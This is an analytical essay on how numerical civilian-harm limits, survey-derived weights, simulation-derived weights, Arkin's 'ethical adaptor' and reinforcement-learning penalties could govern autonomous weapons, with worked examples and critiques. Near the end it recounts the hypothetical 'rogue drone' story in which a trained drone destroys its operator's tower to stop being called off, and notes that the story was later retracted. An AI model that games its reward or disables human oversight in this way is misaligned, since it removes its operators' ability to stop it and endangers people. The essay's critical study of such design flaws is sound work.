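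The estimate also assumes that the staff have identified the target correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2009 that most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentification. Suppose a weapon detects a lone vehicle on an empty road and assigns a 95% probability that it is a military truck. The estimated harm to bystanders is zero. But if the remaining 5% is the probability that it is a family car with four people inside, the strike kills 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 civilians on average. The harm estimate should therefore include people the weapon may have mistaken for the target, which requires a calibrated identification score.

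Several critics doubted that anyone was checking the estimates. Marc Garlasco, a former US military targeter who advises the Dutch group PAX, told Defense Daily that the military had stopped ground investigations in 2015 and never compared expected deaths with actual ones. When he worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the population figures came from historical census data. Larry Lewis, an analyst who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said predicted and actual harm differed and that the military needed statistics to calibrate its tools. The Pentagon replied that such statistics were generally impractical because civilian casualties have many causes.

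Another Defense Daily article presents the argument that better checking would protect civilians where estimates are too low and give commanders more freedom where they are too high. Better checking would therefore not necessarily mean fewer strikes.

The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had been neither effective nor useful. The version of the instruction that removed it, 3160.01C, is classified, so outsiders can't see what replaced it. In December 2023 the Defense Department issued a separate instruction on civilian harm, which covers planning, investigations and responses to victims but does not restore a numerical cut-off. In 2025 the department moved to close offices set up to carry out this policy. It has not publicly announced a new cut-off value.

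### Experts disagree about the number

A designer who can't copy the limit from current US doctrine might ask experts to choose one. *Unreliable Protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, European Journal of International Law, 2020) tested how well that would work. It surveyed 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Participants read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

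Neither the experts nor the officers converged on an answer. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that the level of agreement differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan said that the team had hoped experts could supply a coefficient for converting military value into a permitted number of casualties, but they couldn't. This is consistent with the argument that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit of measurement.

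Even so, the experts and officers, unlike the laypeople, did well on a test of whether their judgements responded to relevant factors. People can agree that a more important target justifies more risk and still choose very different numbers for the same target.

Two scenarios can't show how much officers disagree in a working headquarters, where shared orders, intelligence and legal advice may well lead them to agree more. But if they agree because their orders contain the same cut-off value, their agreement is not evidence that the value is right.

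Because of this disagreement, a limit "set by experts" depends heavily on who is on the panel and how the organisers combine the answers. Suppose five officers set the limit for a particular strike at 0, 2, 5, 20 and 100 civilian deaths. The median is 5, and the average is 25.4. If the officer who said 2 is replaced by one who says 20, the median rises to 20. A reviewer who sees only the final figure can't tell that it depended on one appointment, so they should ask for every answer and the rule for combining them.

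Experts can still help where they agree. They could rank types of target by importance, or identify strikes that almost all of them would reject. Someone with the authority to accept responsibility would then have to choose the limit, without presenting it as an expert finding.

Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the institute, instead thinks proportionality should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards, since people can't agree on the number. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance, and suggests turning to virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding. Both suggestions make more sense for a commander than for a weapon, which needs a numerical value set before launch.

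In Just Security, Janina Dill described a related project that combined a survey with in-depth interviews of military practitioners, partly to learn whether commanders share a view of proportionate harm. She was responding to critics who saw dangers in asking people without military expertise. Officers in Statman's study disagreed with one another, which suggests that excluding civilians from the survey would not produce a single number.

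### Averages, percentiles and the worst cases

Even an agreed limit of three deaths would be ambiguous, because the weapon has to compare it with a forecast that covers several possible outcomes. Suppose one action always causes two deaths. Another causes none nine times in ten and 20 otherwise. The second action's average is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2

A limit of three on the average therefore allows both actions.

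The limit could instead apply to the 95th percentile, the smallest number of deaths that has at least a 95% chance of not being exceeded. This is two for the first action. The second action has only a 90% chance of causing no deaths, so its 95th percentile is 20, and the same limit of three now blocks it.

Percentiles have a weakness of their own, which a third action with a 4% chance of 50 deaths makes clear.

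| Action | Average | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two deaths every time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% chance of 20 deaths | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 4% chance of 50 deaths | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

At the 90th percentile, the second action looks safer than the first. At the 95th, the third action looks harmless because its disaster falls entirely within the 5% of outcomes that the measure excludes, and it would look just as harmless if the disaster killed 5,000 people. Averaging the worst 5% of outcomes avoids this problem. For the third action, those outcomes are the 4% chance of 50 deaths and a 1% chance of none, so the average is (0.04 × 50) ÷ 0.05 = 40 deaths.

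The choice between these measures is partly ethical. A percentile limit that allows the first action but blocks the second permits two certain deaths while ruling out a 90% chance that nobody dies. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths over many strikes would regard the two actions as equal. The best argument for the percentile limit is that the radar is worth the same whichever outcome occurs, and destroying it may justify two deaths but not 20. The law refers to the harm an attacker expects, but it doesn't specify whether this means an average or a percentile.

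Most of this could be dealt with by limiting both average harm, to restrain the usual harm, and harm in the worst 5% of outcomes, to restrain disasters. The
second limit is much harder to test. If 95th-percentile forecasts are accurate, actual harm should exceed them in no more than about five of every 100 strikes. An evaluator who found 15 would know that the forecasts were too optimistic, but only if somebody had investigated all 100 strikes.

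### Limits on a strike and on a campaign

A limit on expected deaths per strike does not cap the total, which also depends on the number of strikes. If the limit is two deaths per strike, 500 strikes could cause 1,000 expected deaths. Even a limit of zero allows some harm if the estimate omits passersby. If strikes forecast to cause no deaths kill an average of 0.2 passersby each, 500 of them would kill about 100 people.

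Rare disasters also become likely with repetition. If strikes go wrong independently, a commander who approves the second action from the table ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of at least one strike that kills 20 people. If all ten weapons rely on the same outdated map, they may have a 10% chance of all going wrong together and killing 200. The average death toll is 20 in both cases, so a reviewer needs to know which sources of error the weapons share.

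Staff can also divide expected harm between strikes. Under a limit of three expected civilian deaths per strike, an attack on a compound with four expected deaths would be blocked, but if staff list the compound as two targets with two expected deaths each, both attacks would be allowed.

A cumulative limit would address these problems, but adding another number to each weapon would not be enough to implement it. Somebody has to define the area, period and forces the limit covers, because a total that resets daily restrains very little. The count also has to include actual civilian deaths as investigators discover them. A count based only on forecasts would have stayed near zero for much of the campaign against the Islamic State, however many civilians died.

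Weapons under a combined limit also need a shared count of expected civilian deaths. Suppose ten drones have a combined limit of 20. If each keeps its own copy of the count and jamming cuts the links between them, each could use the full 20, for a total of 200. The safe alternative is to give each drone an allowance of two before launch. One drone may then be unable to attack an important target while another returns with its allowance unused. Commanders would have to accept that loss in exchange for a limit that works without communications.

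When the total reaches the limit, the weapons should stop attacking until a named person has reviewed what went wrong. This limit would be a policy choice, applied in addition to the legal judgement about each strike.

### The danger that a limit becomes a quota

Critics of numerical limits fear that people will treat a permitted number as an entitlement. Gersten's account gives this fear some support. In his illustration, a commander with a limit of six and four people near the target decides to strike because four is within the limit, without thinking harder about those four people. The casualty allowances reported in Gaza have raised the same fear on a larger scale.

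Code can also produce this effect without anyone becoming callous, as when the ethical governor found an attack within the limit and stopped searching for a less harmful one.

Supporters reply that removing the number doesn't remove the willingness to accept deaths. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that a cut-off value forces commanders to discuss, before they enter a conflict, which civilian casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to less civilian harm. That is plausible, but governments may also choose low values for less intense campaigns, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of the number.

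David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that setting the limit at zero backfires. He says it goes far beyond what the law requires and, by prolonging a war, gives a group such as the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He is objecting to a particular value, which a government can debate only because someone stated it. If each officer applies a private limit, nobody can ask whether it is too high, whether it differs between units or who changed it.

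This reply is stronger for autonomous weapons than for commanders. When the Pentagon dropped the cut-off value, its officers still had to judge each strike. If a designer removes the harm limit from a weapon and does not replace it, the software will attack any target that passes the other checks, regardless of who is nearby. This has the same effect as allowing unlimited civilian harm, although that allowance is not written down anywhere.

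Reviewers can look for signs of a quota in the distribution of forecasts. If the limit is three, and staff or software produce many forecasts of exactly three but hardly any of four, somebody may be adjusting the estimates to get strikes approved. Planners might also produce that pattern honestly by redesigning strikes that would exceed the limit, so reviewers should compare the forecasts with the harm that investigators later find.

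## Weighting competing considerations by survey and simulation

A limit on expected harm rules out some strikes but doesn't rank the rest. Suppose a loitering munition finds a radar beside a bus stop. It can strike now, or wait 20 minutes for the passengers to leave and risk losing the radar. If both options are within the limit, the software has to compare civilian harm with delay, usually by giving each a weight. Georgia Tech's ethical adaptor, which accompanies the ethical governor and withdraws weapons from use as a running "guilt" score rises, also relies on weights.

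Designers can set the weights by surveying people or by having software calculate them from simulated missions. Either way, a reviewer has to find out what the resulting weights mean.

### Why a weight needs a scale

A weighted sum multiplies an option's score on each consideration by a weight and adds up the results:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a score, each w is a weight, and the weights usually add up to 1. The software picks the option with the highest value.

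An instruction such as "count civilian harm ten times as heavily as delay" is ambiguous unless it specifies units. If the software measures harm in expected deaths and delay in minutes, one death counts as much as ten minutes of delay. If an engineer later switches the delay to hours but leaves the weight at ten, one death counts as much as ten hours of delay, which is 60 times as much as before.

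Even when every score is converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the appropriate weights depend on what somebody has chosen 0 and 1 to stand for. Suppose a commander would accept a delay of up to 30 minutes to prevent one expected death, and the delay scale covers 0 to 60 minutes. If the harm scale covers 0 to 10 expected deaths, preventing one changes the harm score by 0.1, while a 30-minute delay changes the delay score by 0.5. Harm therefore needs five times the weight of delay, or about 0.83 against 0.17. If the harm scale covers only 0 to 2 expected deaths, preventing one changes the harm score by 0.5, and the two weights should be equal. The commander's view is the same in both cases, but someone who saw only the weights would think a weapon with the first set was much more careful with civilians than a weapon with the second.

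Weighted sums also let a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a manual for British civil servants, warns about this and suggests setting absolute minimums that remove unacceptable options before anyone compares the rest. In a weapon, the prohibitions, the identification threshold and the harm limits should remove unacceptable actions in the same way. Weights are then useful only for choosing among the actions that pass every check.

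### Asking people for weights

In pairwise comparison, a person says how much more important one consideration is than the other in each pair. If an officer says civilian safety is three times as important as speed, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With more considerations, the answers can conflict. The officer might add that speed is twice as important as saving fuel, which implies civilian safety is six times as important as saving fuel, but then say "four times" when asked about that pair directly. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, a common version of the method, calculates compromise weights from all the answers.

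The word "important" doesn't refer to any particular amount. British guidance on comparing policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of someone buying a family car. Safety is important, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should have little weight in choosing between them. The guidance recommends "swing weighting" instead. Participants first decide which criterion has the most significant difference between its best and worst options, and give that difference a weight of 100. They then compare the other differences with it, so a difference that matters half as much gets 50.

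A trade-off question is phrased in amounts, such as "How many minutes of delay would you accept to reduce the expected deaths from two to one?" The answer determines the weight once somebody has fixed the scales, as in the commander's case. An officer reviewing the answer can also judge whether 30 minutes is right more easily than whether a weight of 0.83 is.

Even a good answer may not apply in every case. A commander who would wait 30 minutes to prevent the first expected death might wait much longer to prevent the tenth, since ten deaths could make the strike excessive. A simple weighted sum misses this difference because it uses the same exchange rate between delay and every death. Officers may also give very different answers, as experts did when researchers asked them about acceptable casualties.

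### What the Delft surveys measured

Ilse Verdiesen, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has run several of the few surveys about the values people attach to autonomous weapons. For her master's thesis, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2017), she asked people to rank four principles from medical ethics by how well they applied to these weapons. The 57 people who completed the survey ranked non-maleficence (not intentionally harming others) first, followed by beneficence (benefiting society), justice and autonomy. When they chose five values from a longer list, they most often picked security, intelligence, responsibility, justice and social order.

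The survey ranking gives the order of the principles but not the spacing between them. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 fit it, but so do 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, or 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Suppose one action scores 1 on non-maleficence and 0 on everything else, and a second scores 0 on non-maleficence and 1 on everything else. The second action scores higher under the nearly equal weights, by 0.72 to 0.28, but the first scores higher under the steepest weights, by 0.70 to 0.30.

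The question was also about which principles were "applicable", so respondents may have put non-maleficence first because they thought autonomous weapons would violate it. They came largely from social media, a blog and contacts at MIT, so they don't represent the public or any armed force.

*Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) reports a larger survey, which used a scenario in which a military convoy is approaching a camp near Mosul with a drone overhead. The drone detects a vehicle speeding towards the convoy with four people and what look like large weapons inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. The drone attacks, killing all four people and five children playing near the road.

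Participants read one of three versions. In one, a person operated the drone. In another, the drone was autonomous. In the third, it was autonomous and the text added that it independently weighed the pros and cons of several options. Participants then rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), such as "The actions of the drone respect human dignity."

One group consisted of 239 military and civilian staff at the Dutch defence ministry. Their average rating for respect for human dignity was 36 for the human-operated drone, 28 for the autonomous one and 24 for the one that weighed its options. Their average worry about the drone's actions was 53 for the human-operated drone and around 70 for the autonomous versions. The other group, 294 civilians recruited online, also worried more about the autonomous drones but saw no real difference in respect for dignity.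 The defence staff blamed the human-operated drone more, while the civilians blamed the autonomous ones more.

These results are decent evidence that who makes the decision matters to people even when the outcome is the same. They bear on whether a state should use an autonomous weapon at all, but they don't help set the weights inside one, because the attack killed the same nine people in every version. To learn how people weigh children's lives against the convoy's safety, researchers would have to vary both the number of children at risk and the danger to the convoy, then see when people changed their minds. An earlier pilot in Verdiesen's thesis compared attacks with and without collateral damage and found much lower support when bystanders died. But it didn't vary the military gain, so it can't show how much gain people thought would justify a death.

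Verdiesen and colleagues call their study exploratory. They say that the samples weren't representative, that they hadn't tested whether the questions measured the intended values, and that anxiety is an emotion rather than a moral value.

### Weights from the variance of simulated outcomes

Asking people is also slow. A computer can generate thousands of battlefield situations, each with its own trade-offs, which is more than any panel of officers can weigh. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) of the University of New South Wales in Canberra proposed calculating the weights from the simulations instead. The US Defense Department partly supported the project.

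They consider a measure informative if it behaves differently under different options, so they look at its variance, which describes how widely its values spread around their average. They argue that "risk to the troops" should have less weight if its variance is the same in simple situations as in ethically complex ones than if its variance rises in the complex ones.

In their example, an autonomous weapon protects a patrol from approaching armoured vehicles. They compare two scenarios, and using the weapon is more favourable in the one with the higher score. Protecting friendly forces is more prominent in Scenario 1. Scenario 2 is more ethically complex, and the weapon is less likely to attack. The two measures are force protection, which stands for military advantage, and proportionality, where a higher value means the weapon is more likely to be permitted to attack. The data are synthetic,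 with 300 samples for each combination of scenario and measure.

| Scenario | Average force protection | Variance of force protection | Average proportionality | Variance of proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 | 7.0 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Scenario 2 | 8 | 2.5 | 10 | 4.0 |

The calculation first finds each scenario's share, p, of a measure's total variance. For force protection, the shares are 7.0 ÷ 9.5 = 0.74 and 2.5 ÷ 9.5 = 0.26. For proportionality, they are 0.2 and 0.8. Akay and colleagues then give three formulas.

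**Entropy.** This describes how evenly the variance is divided between the scenarios:

E = −Σ p log₂ p

With two scenarios, E is 1 if each has half the variance and 0 if one has all of it. E is 0.83 for force protection and 0.72 for proportionality. Each measure's weight is its E divided by the sum of the two, so force protection gets 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.72), or about 0.54.

**Distance from an expert's expectation.** An expert states beforehand how the shares will divide, and the formula compares this expectation, q, with the simulated result:

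D = Σ p log(p ÷ q)

D is 0 if the expert's figures match the simulated shares and grows as they diverge. The expert's figures for force protection, 0.7 and 0.3, were close to the simulated shares, but those for proportionality, 0.1 and 0.9, were further away. Dividing each D by the total gives force protection a weight of only 0.07.

**Entropy difference.** This formula is meant to capture how much a measure adds to the others:

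G = E − Σ (1 − E of each other measure)

Dividing by the total again gives the weights, which are 0.50 each.

| Formula | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Score of Scenario 1 | Score of Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Distance from expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Entropy difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

Scenario 1 wins under two of the formulas and loses under the other. To find where the ranking flips, let w be the weight of force protection and set the two scores equal:

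15w + 4(1 − w) = 8w + 10(1 − w)

This gives 13w = 6, so w is about 0.46. Scenario 1 wins if w is above this threshold, and Scenario 2 wins if it is below. The recommendation therefore depends on which side of the threshold a formula places w, and none of the three formulas provides a moral reason for placing it there.

### What the formulas reward

Akay and colleagues want a measure to have less weight when its variance is similar across the options, but the entropy formula gives it more, because entropy is highest when the variances are equal. If force protection had a variance of 4.75 in both scenarios, its entropy would rise to 1 and its weight from 0.54 to 0.58. If the variances were 9.4 and 0.1, its weight would fall to about 0.10, although by their reasoning it would then be far more informative.

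Using 1 − E instead of E would match the paper's reasoning. But force protection would then get a weight of about 0.38 and Scenario 2 would rank first, so correcting the formula reverses the paper's recommendation.

The entropy-difference formula can't give two measures different weights. For force protection, G is its own entropy minus (1 − the entropy of proportionality), which equals the sum of the two entropies minus 1. G for proportionality is the same. Each weight is therefore 0.50 whatever the simulation finds, unless the entropies add up to exactly 1, in which case the formula divides by zero. The formula could give unequal weights with three or more measures, but a two-measure example can't show whether those weights would make sense.

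The formula that uses the expert's expectation gives a measure no weight if the expert correctly predicts its shares of the variance. If the expert had predicted the correct shares for proportionality, 0.2 and 0.8, D would be 0, the ethical measure would drop out of the decision, and Scenario 1 would win by 15 to 8. Akay and colleagues present this formula as a way to include human judgement, but the expert is only predicting how the variance will divide. An expert could think that proportionality matters more than anything else and still predict its variance perfectly.

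Here too, the ranking depends on how the scores are scaled. Akay and colleagues define their scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but the table has averages of 15, 8, 4 and 10, so somebody would have to rescale them. If an engineer halves the force-protection scores, their averages become 7.5 and 4, and both variances fall to a quarter. The shares stay the same, so the entropy weights do too. But Scenario 1 now scores 5.89 and Scenario 2 scores 6.76, which reverses their ranking.

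Akay and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say the decision-maker must approve each measure's range, which should reflect its importance. This is sensible, but it puts the moral judgement in the scale, and the entropy weight then alters that judgement for reasons unrelated to morality.

Another example from Akay and colleagues shows why this is risky. They argue that if casualties remain high in every military scenario, casualties should get less weight because they contribute less to the decision. A weighted sum already accounts for this, since equal scores add the same amount to every option. Swing weighting can give safety less weight when cars are almost equally safe, because it first rescales the scores so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 100, which exaggerates the small difference. Akay and colleagues don't rescale the scores, so reducing the weight discounts casualties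 twice. And if every option would kill many civilians, the right answer may be to reject them all, which can't be done by changing the weights.

Treating proportionality as one measure among several also creates a legal problem. The legal test already compares civilian harm with military advantage, so adding a separate score for military advantage counts that advantage twice. If an attack is disproportionate, a high score for force protection can't make it lawful. At most, a weighted sum could rank attacks that someone has already judged proportionate.

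### The decisions that people keep

The paper claims less than its formulas might suggest. Akay and colleagues assume that the problem of measuring ethical considerations is already solved, and they leave measures of proportionality for future work. They also acknowledge that their weights describe a different kind of importance from a person's own judgement. People design the measures before the simulation, and the commander remains responsible for any principle that nobody can measure. After the simulation, the commander chooses from a few options that the software has selected.

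British officials make a similar division when deciding on spending. The Government Analysis Function says they may use weighted scoring to narrow a long list of options but must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis on the shortlist. It calls weighted scoring an aid to decision-makers because the method rarely captures everything that matters.

This protection fails if bad weights eliminate the most humane option before the commander sees the shortlist. One remedy is to keep every option that no other option beats or equals on all the measures. In the example, both scenarios would stay on the list because Scenario 1 is better for force protection and Scenario 2 is better for proportionality. Akay and colleagues point out that this becomes impractical with many measures because almost every option is best at something. Even then, the software could reserve a place on the list for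 the option with the lowest expected civilian harm.

They also suggest that an autonomous system could use the method during a mission, running simulations, deriving its own weights and then deciding whether to fire. That would remove the best safeguard in their design, the commander's final choice. The weights could also change between engagements as the simulated variances changed, so a legal reviewer couldn't approve them in advance.

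### Testing how much the weights matter

Sensitivity analysis tests whether changing the weights changes the decision. In the British policy guidance, one option beats another by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others to compensate, puts the second option ahead by 83 to 82.5. The analysts can't say which option is better until they settle which weights are right, but they now know which disagreement to discuss.

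Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, give a more thorough example. They score cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on how well the state using them can understand, predict, override and audit them, and on how much time it has to intervene. Override has a weight of 0.30, understanding and prediction 0.25 each, and time and audit 0.10 each. The weighted total must reach a threshold that depends on how likely the target is to be civilian. When that probability is 0.85, the threshold is 0.875.

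Nayak and colleagues scored eleven real operations, including the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges, and one hypothetical defensive system. The real operations all failed, with scores between 0.19 and 0.66, and the hypothetical system passed with 0.91. Because the weights were a design choice, they varied the weight given to override from 0.15 to 0.45 and adjusted the others in proportion. The threshold moved only between about 0.86 and 0.89, and every pass or fail result stayed the same.

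They also found a stronger argument that doesn't require testing different weights. A weighted average can't be higher than its highest component or lower than its lowest. No real operation scored above 0.70 on any component, and the hypothetical system scored at least 0.85 on all of them, so it ranks above every real operation under any weights. A reviewer should look for this kind of result first, since it makes an argument about weights unnecessary.

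But varying the weights doesn't test the scores. If each of the hypothetical system's scores were more than 0.035 lower, it would fail. When Nayak and colleagues had a language model score the same cases in three separate runs, the hypothetical system got between 0.80 and 0.82 each time, below the threshold. The real operations still failed, by an even wider margin. So only the failures are convincing, at least within this scoring scheme, though the weight sweep alone would have made the pass look secure too.

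Changing the weights also won't necessarily reveal a low score within a good total. A system with perfect scores on everything except override, where it scores 0.60, gets a total of 0.88 and passes. Nayak and colleagues therefore also check each score separately. They found no published study that had asked people to weight these five considerations. They designed an expert panel to do so, which would produce a range of weights instead of a single figure, but they haven't run it.

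A range of survey answers is more useful than a single figure for the munition by the bus stop. Suppose striking now would cause 0.5 expected deaths and waiting 20 minutes would reduce that to 0.1. Waiting prevents 0.4 expected deaths, so it is worthwhile if preventing one death justifies a delay of at least 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 minutes. If the officers who approve the weapon say that preventing one death justifies a delay of between 60 and 120 minutes, the weapon should wait despite their disagreement. If their answers run from 30 to 120 minutes, the choice depends on whose answer the programmer used.

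In that case, the software should take the option with less expected civilian harm, because nobody has established that the extra risk is justified. The law may demand this anyway. If waiting is feasible, the duty to take precautions can require the attacker to wait, even if every officer on the panel would have accepted a weight that favoured striking now.

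## Adjusting the settings from feedback and by machine learning

Surveys and simulations can supply weights before a mission, but a weapon's first real strikes may show that the settings were wrong. Software can then respond by following a preset rule, such as withdrawing weapons after a bad strike. Alternatively, engineers can use machine learning to derive the settings from simulated missions or records of human decisions.

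### The ethical adaptor

Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, presented a prototype that changes a robot's behaviour according to a running score called "guilt". The Georgia Tech team did not claim that the robot feels anything. They calculated the score using the structure of a psychological model that estimates how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation, but changed the output from a probability to an amount of guilt.

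After each strike, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors, reports from people on the ground and any other intelligence. The adaptor compares this with the forecast that the ethical governor made before the strike. It adds guilt if, for any type of damage,

actual damage − forecast damage > t

where t is a tolerance that somebody has set for that type. Criticism from operators can also add guilt. The number of points is

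G = a(β − θ), with β = σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + σ₄n₄ + τ

The terms are:

- G is the guilt that this strike adds to the total.
- a is a mission factor between 0 and 1, which is lower for more important missions.
- β is the seriousness of the incident.
- θ is a guilt threshold set for each robot at the start of the mission.
- n₁ is the number of friendly casualties, and n₂ is the number of civilian casualties.
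- n₃ and n₄ are the civilian casualties and the damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's military necessity allowed.
- Each σ is the weight of one of these four components.
- τ is an adjustment based on input from the operator.

The guilt total never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive class. When the total passes a class's threshold, the adaptor withdraws that class for the rest of the mission. When the total reaches its maximum, the adaptor withdraws all the weapons, and the robot can do only work such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed what happened.

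Arkin and colleagues wrote that the weights had been "assigned arbitrarily by the designer" and described the numbers in their example as placeholders. The numbers are still useful for showing how the formula behaves.

In the example, an uncrewed rotorcraft attacks an enemy unit on a mission of medium importance. The mission factor is 0.75 and the maximum guilt is 100. The software forecasts no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find that the strike killed two civilians, and the aircraft detects that a nearby civilian building is badly damaged. The team counts each wrong forecast as an error of one level, from "none" to "low".

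| Component | Amount | Weight | Points after multiplying by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Underestimate of civilian casualties | 1 level | 50 | 37.5 |
| Underestimate of building damage | 1 level | 25 | 18.75 |
| Total | | | 57.75 |

The calculation leaves out θ and τ, so both are effectively zero. The adaptor withdraws the most destructive class of weapon. A second strike also causes more civilian casualties than forecast. This brings the total to the maximum, and the adaptor withdraws the remaining weapons.

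### Surprise costs more than death

The two deaths add 1.5 points, and the wrong forecasts add 56.25. If the strike had killed ten people and the software still classed the damage as "low", the total would have risen from 57.75 to 63.75, an increase of only about 10%.

The adaptor acts only when damage exceeds the forecast, so a strike that kills 20 civilians as forecast adds nothing to the score automatically. Even if the adaptor counted every death, civilian deaths alone would not take the score past 100 until the 134th. A single friendly casualty has infinite weight, so it triggers the withdrawal of every weapon at once.

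Penalising unexpected deaths is reasonable only if the governor has already blocked any strike with too many expected deaths. The governor is supposed to estimate the deaths before each strike, so an unexpected death is evidence that its forecasts are unreliable and further strikes are risky. But at necessity level 5, the governor's table sets no limit on expected deaths. The governor could permit a strike with a "high" forecast, and the adaptor would add no guilt even if the strike killed many people, because those deaths were expected.

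The mission factor is harder to defend. It is 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same strike adds 77, 57.75 or 38.5 points. Two such strikes would disarm the robot on a mission of low or medium importance, and three would on a mission of high importance. The governor already permits more damage for a more important target, and n₃ and n₄ count only the excess, so the factor allows for military importance a second time by discounting that excess. If the score is meant to detect bad forecasts, the discount is also hard to justify, because a mission's importance does not make a forecast more reliable.

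A programmer would also have to settle what n₃ measures. The team defines it as a number of casualties, but in its example it enters an error of one level. Entering the two deaths instead gives 0.75 × (2 + 100 + 25) = 95.25 points, almost enough to withdraw every weapon after one strike.

The other problem is the infinite weight on friendly casualties. When there are none, the formula multiplies zero by infinity, which has no defined value, and standard computer arithmetic returns "not a number". A check for whether that result is greater than 100 comes out false, so someone who copied the formula literally could build an adaptor that never withdraws anything as long as no friendly soldier is hurt. A separate rule for friendly casualties would avoid this.

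The score also includes only the harm that somebody finds. In the example, people on the ground reported the deaths. Without their report, the aircraft would have recorded only the damage to the building and added 18.75 points. A drone operating far from friendly forces would usually receive no such report, and jamming could block one that was sent. Making the weapon hold fire until a damage assessment arrives would be safer than letting it treat a missing report as evidence of no harm.

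The adaptor can only remove options. A bad weight may leave a robot armed for too long, but it can't make the robot more permissive than it would be without the adaptor. Arkin and colleagues rightly present this as an advantage.

The adaptor doesn't correct the cause of the mistake, though. If an outdated map led to the first bad forecast, the robot uses the same map for its second strike. The team planned a post-mission review that could add new prohibitions but had not implemented it. The team also suggested that simulation or a future reinforcement-learning mechanism could supply many of the arbitrary values.

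Research on artificial guilt then moved away from weapons. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin discussed extending the approach to compassion and remorse in robots that care for children and older people. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) described a project on how robots should handle ethical frameworks that support different actions.

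### Putting a penalty in the reward

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training adjusts the software's policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does, to increase its expected total reward over a mission. Designers have to define the reward, but they don't have to write a rule for every situation.

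The simplest way to include restraint is to subtract a penalty for civilian harm:

reward = mission points − λ × civilian deaths

Suppose the penalty for each death, λ, is 50 points. If a radar is worth 40 points, an attack on it with one expected death scores 40 − 50 = −10, so the software learns to hold fire. If a command post is worth 200 points, an attack on it with three expected deaths scores 200 − 150 = 50, so the software learns to attack.

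Doubling the penalty to 100 changes the second score to −100, so the software holds fire. But a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty of any size. For example, a target worth 400 points would bring the score back up to 100.

No single target has to be very valuable for this to happen, because the software adds up rewards over the whole mission. With the penalty at 50 points per expected death, a strike with three expected deaths would still raise the total score if it opened a route to five radars worth 40 points each. A reviewer who checked only the value of the first target would miss this. A better check is to divide the most points that one strike could lead to by the penalty. Here that is 200 ÷ 50, so training would favor the strike if it had fewer than four expected deaths.

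As with weighted sums, the software has to remove forbidden actions before it compares rewards. An infinite penalty for civilian deaths would not achieve this, because almost every strike carries some small chance of killing a civilian and would therefore score minus infinity.

A penalty can also fail because it covers the wrong thing. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* recounts a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a London conference in 2023 about a drone that turned on the people it worked with. The drone lost points for one way of removing human interference, so it used another and destroyed the tower that its operator used to call off attacks. The conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, later told reporters that Hamilton had misspoken. According to Gizmodo, the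 society said that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military and that the Air Force had run no such simulation. The story illustrates a gap that a reward can have, but it is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

### Setting a limit and letting training find the penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning starts from a limit on expected harm, and the training process works out the penalty needed to meet it. If M is the mission reward, H is the civilian harm and d is the limit, the aim is to

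maximise E[M] subject to E[H] ≤ d

where E means the average over many missions. A common method combines the two in one expression:

L = E[M] − λ(E[H] − d)

The penalty λ is now called a multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy according to L and updating the multiplier:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η(H − d)

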